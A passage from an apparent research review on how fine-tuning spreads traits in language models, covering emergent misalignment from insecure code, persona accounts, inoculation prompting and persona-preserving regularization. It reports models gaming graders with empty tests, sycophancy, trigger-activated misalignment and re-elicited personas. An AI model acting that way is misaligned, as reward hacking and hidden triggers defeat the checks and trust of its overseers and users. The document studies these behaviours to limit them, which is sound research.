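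To test whether the feature helps cause misalignment, the team added its direction to the activations of the original model. The model gave misaligned answers, and more of them as the added vector grew. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models almost completely suppressed misalignment in the one trained on insecure code, but only reduced it in the one trained on bad legal information, so the feature can't be the only cause. Some of the steered answers were also incoherent or ended abruptly.

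A related experiment used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After a grader rewarded it for giving incorrect information or writing vulnerable code, its reasoning occasionally referred to a different role, such as a "bad boy persona".

These results are good evidence that bad training data strengthen something the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also suggests that later training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. But the ease-of-learning account also predicts that training will reuse an existing direction, because reuse requires little change. Marks and colleagues also caution that researchers may overestimate how often reuse occurs, because features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

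The rise in the feature's activity can't be used to predict the effects of a training run, because it appears only after fine-tuning. A developer could instead measure how active the feature is on the training answers before training, much as with a persona vector. It is unclear whether this check would have flagged the insecure code, because the feature responds most strongly to what bad characters say.

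### Characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant takes on traits from characters other than itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of short synthetic stories about humans. In each training example, the user asks for a story without mentioning the trait the researchers are tracking, and the assistant writes one.

One dataset used to train Kimi-K2.6 combined 4,000 stories about a helpful character with 4,000 about a dismissive one. When another character told them not to do something, the helpful character started talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows. A second dataset swapped the two topics, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary conversations after training, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made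 the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. The model had learned both habits, and each persona more often showed the habit of the kind of character it resembled.

The assistant also acquired preferences that no character had stated. In one set of stories, a character's body language suggested that they liked working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, and in a second set it suggested the opposite. Their spoken advice was helpful in both. When asked to choose between the two kinds of task, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on the first set, 16% after the second and 43% after neutral stories. After training on the first set, it also chose logic puzzles over finding comforting films or books more often (61%, compared with 36% after neutral stories), though neither kind of task had appeared in training.

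The paper notes that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. On a strict reading of that account, a story the assistant writes about a rude man is evidence only that the assistant writes stories when asked, and not evidence about its own manners. The results are compatible with a looser reading, in which the stories teach the language model what helpful characters, including the assistant, are like in general. But on the looser reading almost any text about people is evidence about the assistant, so a forecaster has much more to consider and fewer results could prove the account wrong.

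It can be hard to guess which characters the assistant resembles. In a further experiment, researchers wrote stories about helpful characters and changed only the name of the university on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these stories, adopted the habit of the characters linked to elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit of those linked to other universities in 21.7%. Researchers can use this method to measure how close a character is to the assistant, but it requires fine-tuning a model. The measurement would help with forecasting only if it carried over to later training runs.

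### Taking the probabilities literally

Bayes' rule gives quantitative predictions, and some of them look badly wrong. In the worked example, a generally malicious assistant misbehaves half the time, so a model that is 91% likely to act as one should give bad answers to about 45% of unrelated questions. GPT-4o gave bad answers to 6% of the questions Betley's team had preregistered. We could make the example match this result by assuming that malicious characters misbehave in only about 7% of answers outside programming. That is quite possible, since few malicious characters show malice in every conversation, but we would have chosen the number after seeing the result.

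The example is less accurate about reversal. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds against an aligned assistant by 10, while each secure answer divides them by only 1.9. Undoing 6,000 insecure answers would therefore take about 21,500 secure ones, but OpenAI needed only 120 to bring the misalignment score of its insecure-code model down to 0%. Similar examples should count for less than independent ones, which would reduce the discrepancy, but we can't use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much without specifying how the examples depend on each other.

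Very fast reversal may be partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models also seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that differences in answer length largely explained the recovery. After equalising the lengths while preserving the meaning, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. This doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, but it is a reason not to use the speed of recovery to measure how much evidence the examples provided.

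Marks and colleagues also judge the literal view, that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, to be somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and the model has to continue the user's message. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pretrained model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. Evidence about the assistant's character shouldn't affect predictions about a user's coin flip, so training had changed more than how the model represents the assistant.

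A developer who wants to use the persona account before training also needs the priors, which are hard to measure. The developer could have the pretrained model write many conversations and count how often each character appears. But estimating a prior of 0.001 to within about 10% would take some 100,000 conversations, and the developer would have to recognise the character in each. The forecast depends on numbers this small, because the ratio between 0.010 and 0.001 decided the outcome of the example.

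The persona account's list of characters is as great a problem as its priors. If training on insecure code had made GPT-4o sarcastic instead of malicious, the account could have explained that equally well. For a fair test, the forecaster must fix the list and the expected behaviour in advance. Terry's sports-team experiment was a weak test of this kind, and the political division he predicted did not appear. Forecasts based on how traits correlate in humans provide a broader test.

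### The solution that is easiest to reach

The ease-of-learning account compares the parameter changes that would fit the training data, without referring to characters. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model learns general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change in the parameters, and stable if perturbing the parameters leaves the loss low.

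To make this comparison, researchers need a model that has learned only the narrow behaviour, and ordinary training on bad advice tends not to produce one. They can force the narrow solution by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside the trained subject:

total loss = loss on the bad answers + *λ* × average divergence from the original model on other subjects

A large *λ* heavily penalises general misbehaviour, so the model has to learn to give bad advice on one subject only. If it succeeds, the model can learn the narrow solution, and there must be another reason why ordinary training doesn't produce it.

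The toy model with one shared feature shows how efficiency could be that cause. Let the log-odds of a bad answer in the trained context be −4 + 2*w* + *v*, where *w* also affects every other context and *v* affects only this one. To raise the log-odds to +4, training could increase *w* by 4 (the general solution) or *v* by 8 (the narrow solution). With a movement of only 2, the general solution reaches a probability of 50% (a loss of 0.69) and the narrow one reaches 12% (a loss of 2.13). The general solution is more efficient only because *w* is multiplied by 2. If the factor were 0.5, the general solution would need a movement of 16, and the narrow one would be more efficient.

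Stability may not be separate evidence from efficiency. In the toy model, noise of a given size affects both solutions equally. But if a researcher scales the noise to 10% of each solution's parameter change, the narrow solution receives twice as much noise as the general one, because its parameters changed twice as much. It would then look less stable only because it is less efficient. Using the same absolute amount of noise for both solutions would avoid this.

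Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions without adding a penalty. In their financial-advice experiment, some schedules repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate, which might move the model from one solution to another. They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment on other subjects. The largest alignment gap between such runs shrank steadily as they added test questions, as would be expected if the gap came from noise. This supports the idea that training rarely finds the narrow solution by accident. However, the experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the researchers note that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

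If the size of the parameter change determines the outcome, a stronger penalty on that size should favour the general solution even more. Mukherjee and colleagues varied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each test subject, the slope relating unsafe advice in that subject to unsafe advice in the trained subject varied by at most 0.13 between settings. This is only a weak objection to the ease-of-learning account, because when training updates the original parameters directly, ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, whereas efficiency concerns their distance from their values at the start of fine-tuning.

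### Can a developer know this before training?

Efficiency and stability as defined here compare two finished solutions, so measuring them requires training the model twice, once with a penalty that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need. After that training, the developer could just test the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The comparison explains why the behaviour spread, but it could help with forecasting only if its result held for other datasets or models.

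A developer can partly measure which explanation a model would adopt without doing the training run. If they have a direction for general misalignment from an earlier model, or the misaligned-persona feature, they could add it to the original model's activations in small amounts and record how much the loss on the new training answers falls. A steep fall would mean that a small shift toward general misalignment makes the model fit the data much better. The fall should be smaller for insecure code requested by a teacher if the original model already expects insecure code in that context.

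This would measure only one side of the comparison, because the developer still wouldn't know how easily the model could learn the narrow solution. Researchers would need to check such a score on datasets whose effects spread and on datasets whose effects stayed local before anyone could rely on it.

### How pretraining makes a solution easy

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly what determines the factor in front of *w* in a very simple network. An inductive bias is a tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The network's output is a weighted sum of input features, and each feature's weight is the product of a number in the first layer and a number in the second. (Another set of numbers allows negative weights.) Pretraining leaves larger first-layer numbers for the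 features it used. Fine-tuning starts with every second-layer number reset to the same value, *γ*.

Of all the weights that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on a feature depends on a quantity that we can call its readiness, *κ*:

*κ* = 2*c*(1 + *λ*)(1 + √(1 + (*b* / *c*)²)) + *γ*²

Here *b* is the feature's weight after pretraining, and *c* is the overall scale of the network's parameters before pretraining. *λ* describes how that scale is divided between the layers, from −1 (all in the second) to 1 (all in the first).

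Suppose two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, as malice and insecure code do in the training answers. The data then determine only the sum of their new weights. At the minimum, the penalty must rise equally fast with each weight, or training could reduce the total penalty by shifting weight from one feature to the other. The penalty on a weight *z* rises at a rate of ½ arcsinh(2*z* / *κ*), so the two rates are equal only when *z* / *κ* is the same for both features. Each feature's share of the sum is therefore proportional to its *κ*.

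Let general malice have a pretraining weight of 1 and malice only in code a weight of 0, with *λ* = 0:

| Starting scale *c* | Reset value *γ* | *κ*, general | *κ*, code only | Share of the change in general malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.21 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.21 | 4.40 | 59% |
| 10 | 0 | 40.1 | 40.0 | 50% |

In the top row, pretraining strongly biases the network towards the feature that pretraining used, but in the bottom row it hardly does, although the pretraining and fine-tuning data are the same in both. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the fine-tuning data alone. In this network, a feature is easy to learn because pretraining used it, so prior plausibility and ease of learning are nearly the same thing.

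The result is hard to apply to a chat model. The theorem assumes squared error, training to an exact fit, and a network whose output is zero when fine-tuning begins. A chat model already has a full set of learned behaviours at that point. Anguita and colleagues found that the same starting values affected generalisation in image classifiers and in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. They studied how well a network learns its new task and did not measure whether a trait spreads to other contexts.

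### Fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two explanations a network would adopt, without looking at its parameters. They trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. The network could memorise the *D* urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could count the balls so far and allow for any possible urn. The second method is less accurate on the training urns but also works on new ones.

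Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's predictions as a weighted average of these two strategies. In simplified form, the weights come from

log-odds of memorising = accumulated advantage in fit − extra complexity

Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 per sequence but is 50 units more complex than counting. After 1,000 sequences its total advantage in loss is 10, which is less than 50, so the network mostly counts. After 10,000 sequences the advantage is 100, and the network has switched to memorising. Adding urns makes memorising more complex and delays the switch. After the researchers fitted the full version's three constants to some of the trained networks, it predicted the outputs of others almost perfectly, across different numbers of urns and lengths of training.

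The formula gives a reason why broad misalignment would persist as a model trains on insecure code. If malice only in code fits the training answers no better than general malice, further training won't favour it, and the model should keep the simpler explanation, general malice. If the narrow explanation fits even slightly better, the model should eventually adopt it. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this switch. In most of their settings, broad misalignment continued to grow as the training loss fell. Their runs may have been too short to show a switch, or the two explanations may have fitted equally well.

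The urn case was easier to analyse because the researchers could write down both strategies exactly and calculate what each would predict. Nobody can write down general malice that exactly, or calculate how much complexity it adds to a model already trained on text about many villains.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The persona account differs from the ease-of-learning account only if its priors are limited to priors over recognisable characters and its evidence to what a reader could find in the text. If "prior" instead covers anything that makes one solution more likely than another before training, it includes how easy a solution is to reach, and the two accounts can never disagree. Marks and colleagues themselves argue that training probably reuses personas because reuse is a simple way to fit the data.

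One test of the persona account is to change what an example means while keeping the answer nearly the same. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when the requests in its training data said that the insecure code was for teaching. The persona account predicts this, because a helpful assistant would give a teacher what they ask for. Inoculation prompting uses the same reasoning. The ease-of-learning account can explain the result if the stated purpose makes the answers less surprising to the original model, but it would not have predicted the result without a measurement of that surprise. Nadaf did not find the same protection in a small Qwen model, which is a problem for the persona account unless small models are worse at inferring character from a request.

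Subliminal learning favours the ease-of-learning account, because a reader couldn't tell from a list of numbers that its author loves cats, whereas overlapping gradients can explain the transfer of that preference. The persona account also has difficulty explaining why some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with only one of two random seeds, since the evidence in the training data was the same.

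In another test, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same unsafe advice but updated only three consecutive layers, at either the start or the end of the network. If only the examples' evidence about character mattered, two models that had learned the trained behaviour equally well should show it equally often in other subjects. For medical advice tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If unsafe answers started at 2.3% in both subjects and training raised them to 50% in medicine, these slopes would give about 23% and 10% on do-it-yourself questions. Across five models, training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first in 48 of 50 comparisons.

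Which layers are trained therefore affects how far unsafe advice spreads, which fits the ease-of-learning account if the general solution is harder to build in late layers. But sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. When they added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one layer at a time, the effect was strongest in the middle of the network, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layers where a persona is easiest to evoke are not the layers where training spreads it furthest, and neither account yet explains why.

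## The prompt under which a behaviour is trained

The goblin experiment by Zhao and colleagues kept the training answers fixed and varied only the system prompt. In the same study, they also taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B short mathematical reasoning, reward hacking and sycophancy under the same 15 prompts, which included descriptions of a secretary, a merchant, a cyborg and an angel. Across all four behaviours, they fine-tuned 120 models. For sycophancy, they trained the models to praise users who had solved an arithmetic problem correctly, then tested them on users who had made a mistake.

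They explain the differences in spread with the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which there is a shared default persona and also local personas, each belonging to one prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour appears everywhere, while training under a distant prompt mostly changes a local persona, so the behaviour stays under that prompt. In the toy model, the default persona corresponds to the number *w* that all contexts share, and a local persona corresponds to one context's own *v*. The Persona Hierarchy Model adds a claim about which prompts involve *w* most.

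### Distance from the default prompt

To test this claim before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt lies from the default in the original model:

1. They placed the system prompt before each of 10,000 web texts and recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer.
2. They averaged these activations, which gives a vector *μ*(prompt).
3. They did the same with no system prompt, which gives *μ*(default).
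4. They calculated 1 − cosine similarity between the two vectors at each of several middle layers and averaged the results.

The same texts follow every prompt, so the difference between two averages comes mainly from the prompts. The distances are small. The distance for the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction was 0.0221, which corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees.

Narrowness (the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under the others) rose with distance. (The paper's abstract reverses this relationship, apparently by mistake.) The correlations were calculated within each behaviour and then averaged. The Pearson correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, and the Spearman correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. Based on the squared Pearson figures, distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The lower Spearman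 correlations suggest that a few extreme prompts contribute much of the effect.

With 15 prompts, a correlation of 0.59 for a single behaviour would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.85. The evidence from all four behaviours together is stronger, though they share the same prompts. Some of the prompts, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise," also request a trained behaviour. Such a prompt may be far from the default, but it could also confine the behaviour by asking for it, as inoculation prompting does.

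The distance can be used to rank prompts but not to predict how far a behaviour will spread, because it is the same whatever behaviour the developer intends to train. Under the Nerdy line, the distance was 0.0221 for all three behaviours, but narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The experiments also cover only fixed system prompts, not contexts established during a conversation.

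### The Assistant Axis

The idea of a default persona with a definite location comes partly from *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They asked three chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role over the answers in which the model played it. They then looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Along the direction of greatest variation, the models' default answers lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. Evaluators and reviewers were also near that end, while bards and ghosts were near the other. Along the next nine directions, the default answers lay between 27% and 50% of the way in.

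The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of averages:

Assistant Axis = average activation of default answers − average of the role vectors

Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity completely. A base model reading the same answers had nearly the same main directions, so these directions probably form before assistant training.

Zhao and colleagues' distance counts a difference in any direction, so a prompt of random tokens can be as far from the default as a prompt that gives the model an angel persona, though for different reasons. Measuring each prompt's position along the Assistant Axis would isolate the part of the difference that concerns persona. Zhao and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it remains open whether persona in particular predicts narrowness or whether any large difference between prompts does.

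### Which part of the input the behaviour depends on

The input to a chat model ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's answer and are the same under every system prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model under its training prompt and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either at the system prompt or at those final tokens. If the replacement makes the behaviour rarer, the behaviour depended on the activations that were replaced.

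Goblin habits that had stayed narrow depended mostly on the system prompt, while the broad habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" depended mostly on the closing tokens. In a model that learned reward hacking under that same prompt, replacing the closing tokens' activations at layer 16 lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

This gives a plausible mechanism for spread, because a change that responds to the closing tokens is active in every conversation. It is weaker evidence that those tokens carry a persona, because their activations can contain information from the system prompt and the user's message, which the model reads first.

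### Moving a prompt towards the default

If distance helps make a behaviour narrow, reducing the distance should make the behaviour spread further. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer 8,000 web texts under the Nerdy line exactly as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it a behaviour under the same line. The table compares this first stage with several others, in which the model learned to imitate its own answers under a different prompt. In the last row, the first stage did not involve the Nerdy line.

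| First stage | Distance afterwards | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Nerdy imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Nerdy imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

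Imitating the default reduced narrowness the most for all three behaviours. Under a prompt describing a competitive person, the same treatment cut reward-hacking narrowness from 34.6 to 2.0. These numbers can also change for other reasons. In the last row, the distance hardly changed, but sycophancy narrowness fell by 9.1 points and reward-hacking narrowness rose by 7.5. The 10.6-point fall for goblins is therefore not much larger than the background variation, even though the distance fell by 94% in that case.

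The experiment is good evidence that the relationship isn't just due to the researchers' choice of prompts. But the result can be explained more simply, without personas. The first stage taught the model to ignore the Nerdy line, and a model that ignores a prompt can't easily learn to make a new behaviour depend on it.

Earlier training under the default prompt had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues taught a model a behaviour with no system prompt and then trained it again under other prompts. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. When both taught reward hacking, it fell from 51.0 to 5.8. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the first stage had already spread the behaviour. After one stage of goblin training, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second stage raised this to 68.0%, but without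 the first stage it would have been 0.4%. For reward hacking, the second stage added only 2.6 points under the prompt it used and 6.5 under other prompts, so almost all of the spread came from the first stage.

Pairs of different behaviours avoid this problem. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 when the model had learned the goblin habit first. A developer who estimates spread from a prompt's distance should therefore measure that distance on the exact model they will train, because an earlier fine-tune may have changed it.

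### Preserving the default behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also turned their account into a method for limiting spread, persona-preserving regularization (PPR). It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

total loss = loss on the training answers under the training prompt + KL(original model, trained model) under the default prompt

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The training penalizes the model for changing when there is no system prompt, but not for changing under the training prompt. This resembles the penalty used to make a model learn bad advice on only one subject, except that it limits the change to one prompt instead of one subject.

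The researchers tested PPR with the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", under which behaviours normally spread widely. The table gives the rate of the trained behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, ordinary | Training prompt, PPR | Other prompts, ordinary | Other prompts, PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
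| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but the behaviour also became rare under prompts that the training never used, such as one describing a noir detective. A behaviour therefore doesn't have to spread between prompts just because they are similar. The model can learn to distinguish "You are a helpful assistant" from an empty system prompt if training rewards the distinction.

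PPR also worked when the training prompt was an arbitrary trigger. Llama learned to give risky financial advice under the prompt "The session number is 849172." After ordinary training, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with this prompt and 48.8% without it. After training with PPR, the rates were 68.8% with the prompt and 3.3% without it.

These results fit the Persona Hierarchy Model, but the toy model also predicts them. Penalising change in any untrained context discourages movement in *w*, which protects every other context. The default would be special only if preserving it worked better than preserving the noir detective, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for the default.

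### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Another way to limit spread, called inoculation prompting, is to request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and then remove that prompt when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without such a prompt, GPT-4.1 learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the examples began with "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

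The same method reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each dataset normally caused some broad misalignment, but adding the prompt left very little. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, so they had not simply failed to learn it.

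The prompt's effect depended on its content. When the model was trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also protected it from misalignment. A similarly worded placebo that mentioned only that users often ask for code didn't protect it, and neither did a meaningless string. In a further test, the model learned to write insecure code only in response to a hidden trigger. A prompt describing an evil assistant did little to prevent misalignment in this test, but one describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" was effective, even though it didn't name the trigger.

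An account based on distance alone does not easily explain these controls. Zhao and colleagues found that an unusual prompt could keep the goblin behaviour from spreading even though the prompt did not mention goblins, whereas Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts did not keep misalignment from spreading. The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments used different models and nobody measured the distances of Tan's prompts. The result with the session-number trigger is consistent with the placebo result, since misalignment spread widely even though the trigger line had nothing to do with it.

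### Why a request limits what the model learns

On the persona account, complying with a request is weak evidence of character. In the Bayesian example, the aligned assistant lost almost all its probability because it had only a 0.05 chance of giving each insecure answer. If the prompt requested insecure code, that chance might rise to 0.5, the same as for the two malicious explanations. All three would then give the training answers equal probability, so even six thousand examples would leave the aligned assistant at 98.9%, general malice at 1.0% and malice only in code at 0.1%.

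The protection is fragile if the match is imperfect. If the chance were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the aligned explanation would still have a probability of 90.6% after ten answers, but almost zero after a hundred. Read literally, Bayes' rule implies that a partly effective prompt only delays misalignment. The example also doesn't explain why Tan's inoculated models kept writing insecure code when nobody asked for it. If the probabilities had not moved, the models should have written it only about 5% of the time.

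Tan and colleagues offer an explanation closer to the ease-of-learning account. They propose that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals. A learned association can therefore replace a direct instruction, but not reliably.

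### Choosing an inoculation prompt before training

If the explanation based on surprise is right, a developer can compare prompts without training on any of them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed measuring how strongly each prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. They express the forecast as

level after training = level before training + *k* × (level the training data rewards − level the prompt elicits before training)

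The levels before and after training are both measured without the inoculation prompt. *k* is the change without the prompt divided by the change with it, so it measures how much of what the model learns carries over when the prompt is absent.

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10% of answers, the training data would raise this to 90%, and *k* is 1. If the training prompt already elicits sycophancy in 70% of answers, the model has 20 points left to learn and ends at 30% without the prompt. A prompt that elicits 90% leaves nothing to learn, so the model stays at 10%.

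Among the prompts Wichers and colleagues tried, those that elicited a behaviour more strongly tended to protect against it better. The Pearson correlation was 0.90 for a model learning to rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking in Mixtral. The measure failed for reward hacking in a base version of Qwen 2. None of the prompts elicited any hacking there, so the formula predicted no protection, yet some protected the model well. Wichers and colleagues think this happened because the base model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording also had effects that were hard to foresee. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

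Inoculation can also block spillover the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, under a prompt that asked only for playfulness. The model did not become more playful in general, but it did not become more empathetic either. The prompt had already made the original model's answers more empathetic, which left less empathy to learn. Sampling from the original model with this prompt could have revealed this before training.

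In those experiments on tone, *k* was close to 1. In Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment, it must have been close to zero under some prompts, since the behaviour reached 63.8% under the training prompt but only 0.4% elsewhere. To forecast the size of spillover, we would need to estimate both how much there is to learn under the prompt and how much of that spreads. Elicitation estimates the first, and distance from the default may help to rank prompts on the second, but neither paper combines them.

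### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models can behave well without a system prompt and badly under a slightly unusual one. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and models trained on secure code did not under that system prompt.

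The effect was stronger for the Hitler persona. Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the persona's trigger format. After training under "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt was restored. Some also gave it under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seed. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to it.

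GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts bring back the trained behaviour in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice under the "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For each of many test prompts, they measured how similar the model's activations were to its average activations over the inoculated training examples. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this similarity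 and the rate of the behaviour, both for this experiment and for a second one on capital letters.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This could help a developer choose which prompts to test after training. It isn't yet a forecast, because Kwon and colleagues measured activations in the fine-tuned model and chose the layer by how well it predicted the behaviour. They also used the raw rate of the behaviour instead of its increase over the original model's rate. Some test prompts openly ask for bad advice or capitals, and the original model would follow some of those requests too.

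How improbable the training answers are for the model may be a better guide before training. In *Conditional misalignment*, models were trained to answer trivia questions incorrectly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers under that prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Two other models were more misaligned under the prompt when their training answers had been more improbable. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially reduce its misalignment.

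More distinctive prompts have not solved the problem so far. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to mark the contexts in which a model could misbehave, but ordinary phrases with a similar meaning, such as "quarantine mode", also raised misalignment.

### Both methods in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues compared inoculation with PPR on Qwen3-4B, which they trained on programming problems with GRPO. The grader accepted test functions that the model wrote, so an empty test earned as much reward as a correct solution. The inoculation prompt described this loophole and told the model to use it. For the other methods, they trained the model under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The table gives averages over three runs.

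| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPR | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

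For RL, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the two models in PPR's penalty, which penalises new habits more heavily. If the original model hacked in 1% of answers and the trained model in 40%, the penalty would be 1.18, compared with 0.46 in the order used for SFT. PPR eliminated hacking even under the training prompt, so it had prevented the model from learning the exploit at all. They suggest that the penalty made hacks too rare for RL to find and reward. PPR's advantage in accuracy over the other methods is less certain, since standard deviations between runs reached 6.3 points.

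Inoculation worked only partly, and its results varied widely. Without a system prompt, the hacking rate averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. One possible reason is that every problem included the name of the test function the grader would call, so the cue for the hack was present with or without the inoculation prompt. Tan's models likewise kept writing insecure code in response to coding requests. But Wichers and colleagues used inoculation with SFT to reduce hacking itself on programming tasks, so a cue in the task doesn't always stop inoculation from working. Anthropic reported success with inoculation in production RL, but for misalignment outside the hacked tasks, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure in this experiment.

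## Why the same lesson spreads differently after different training

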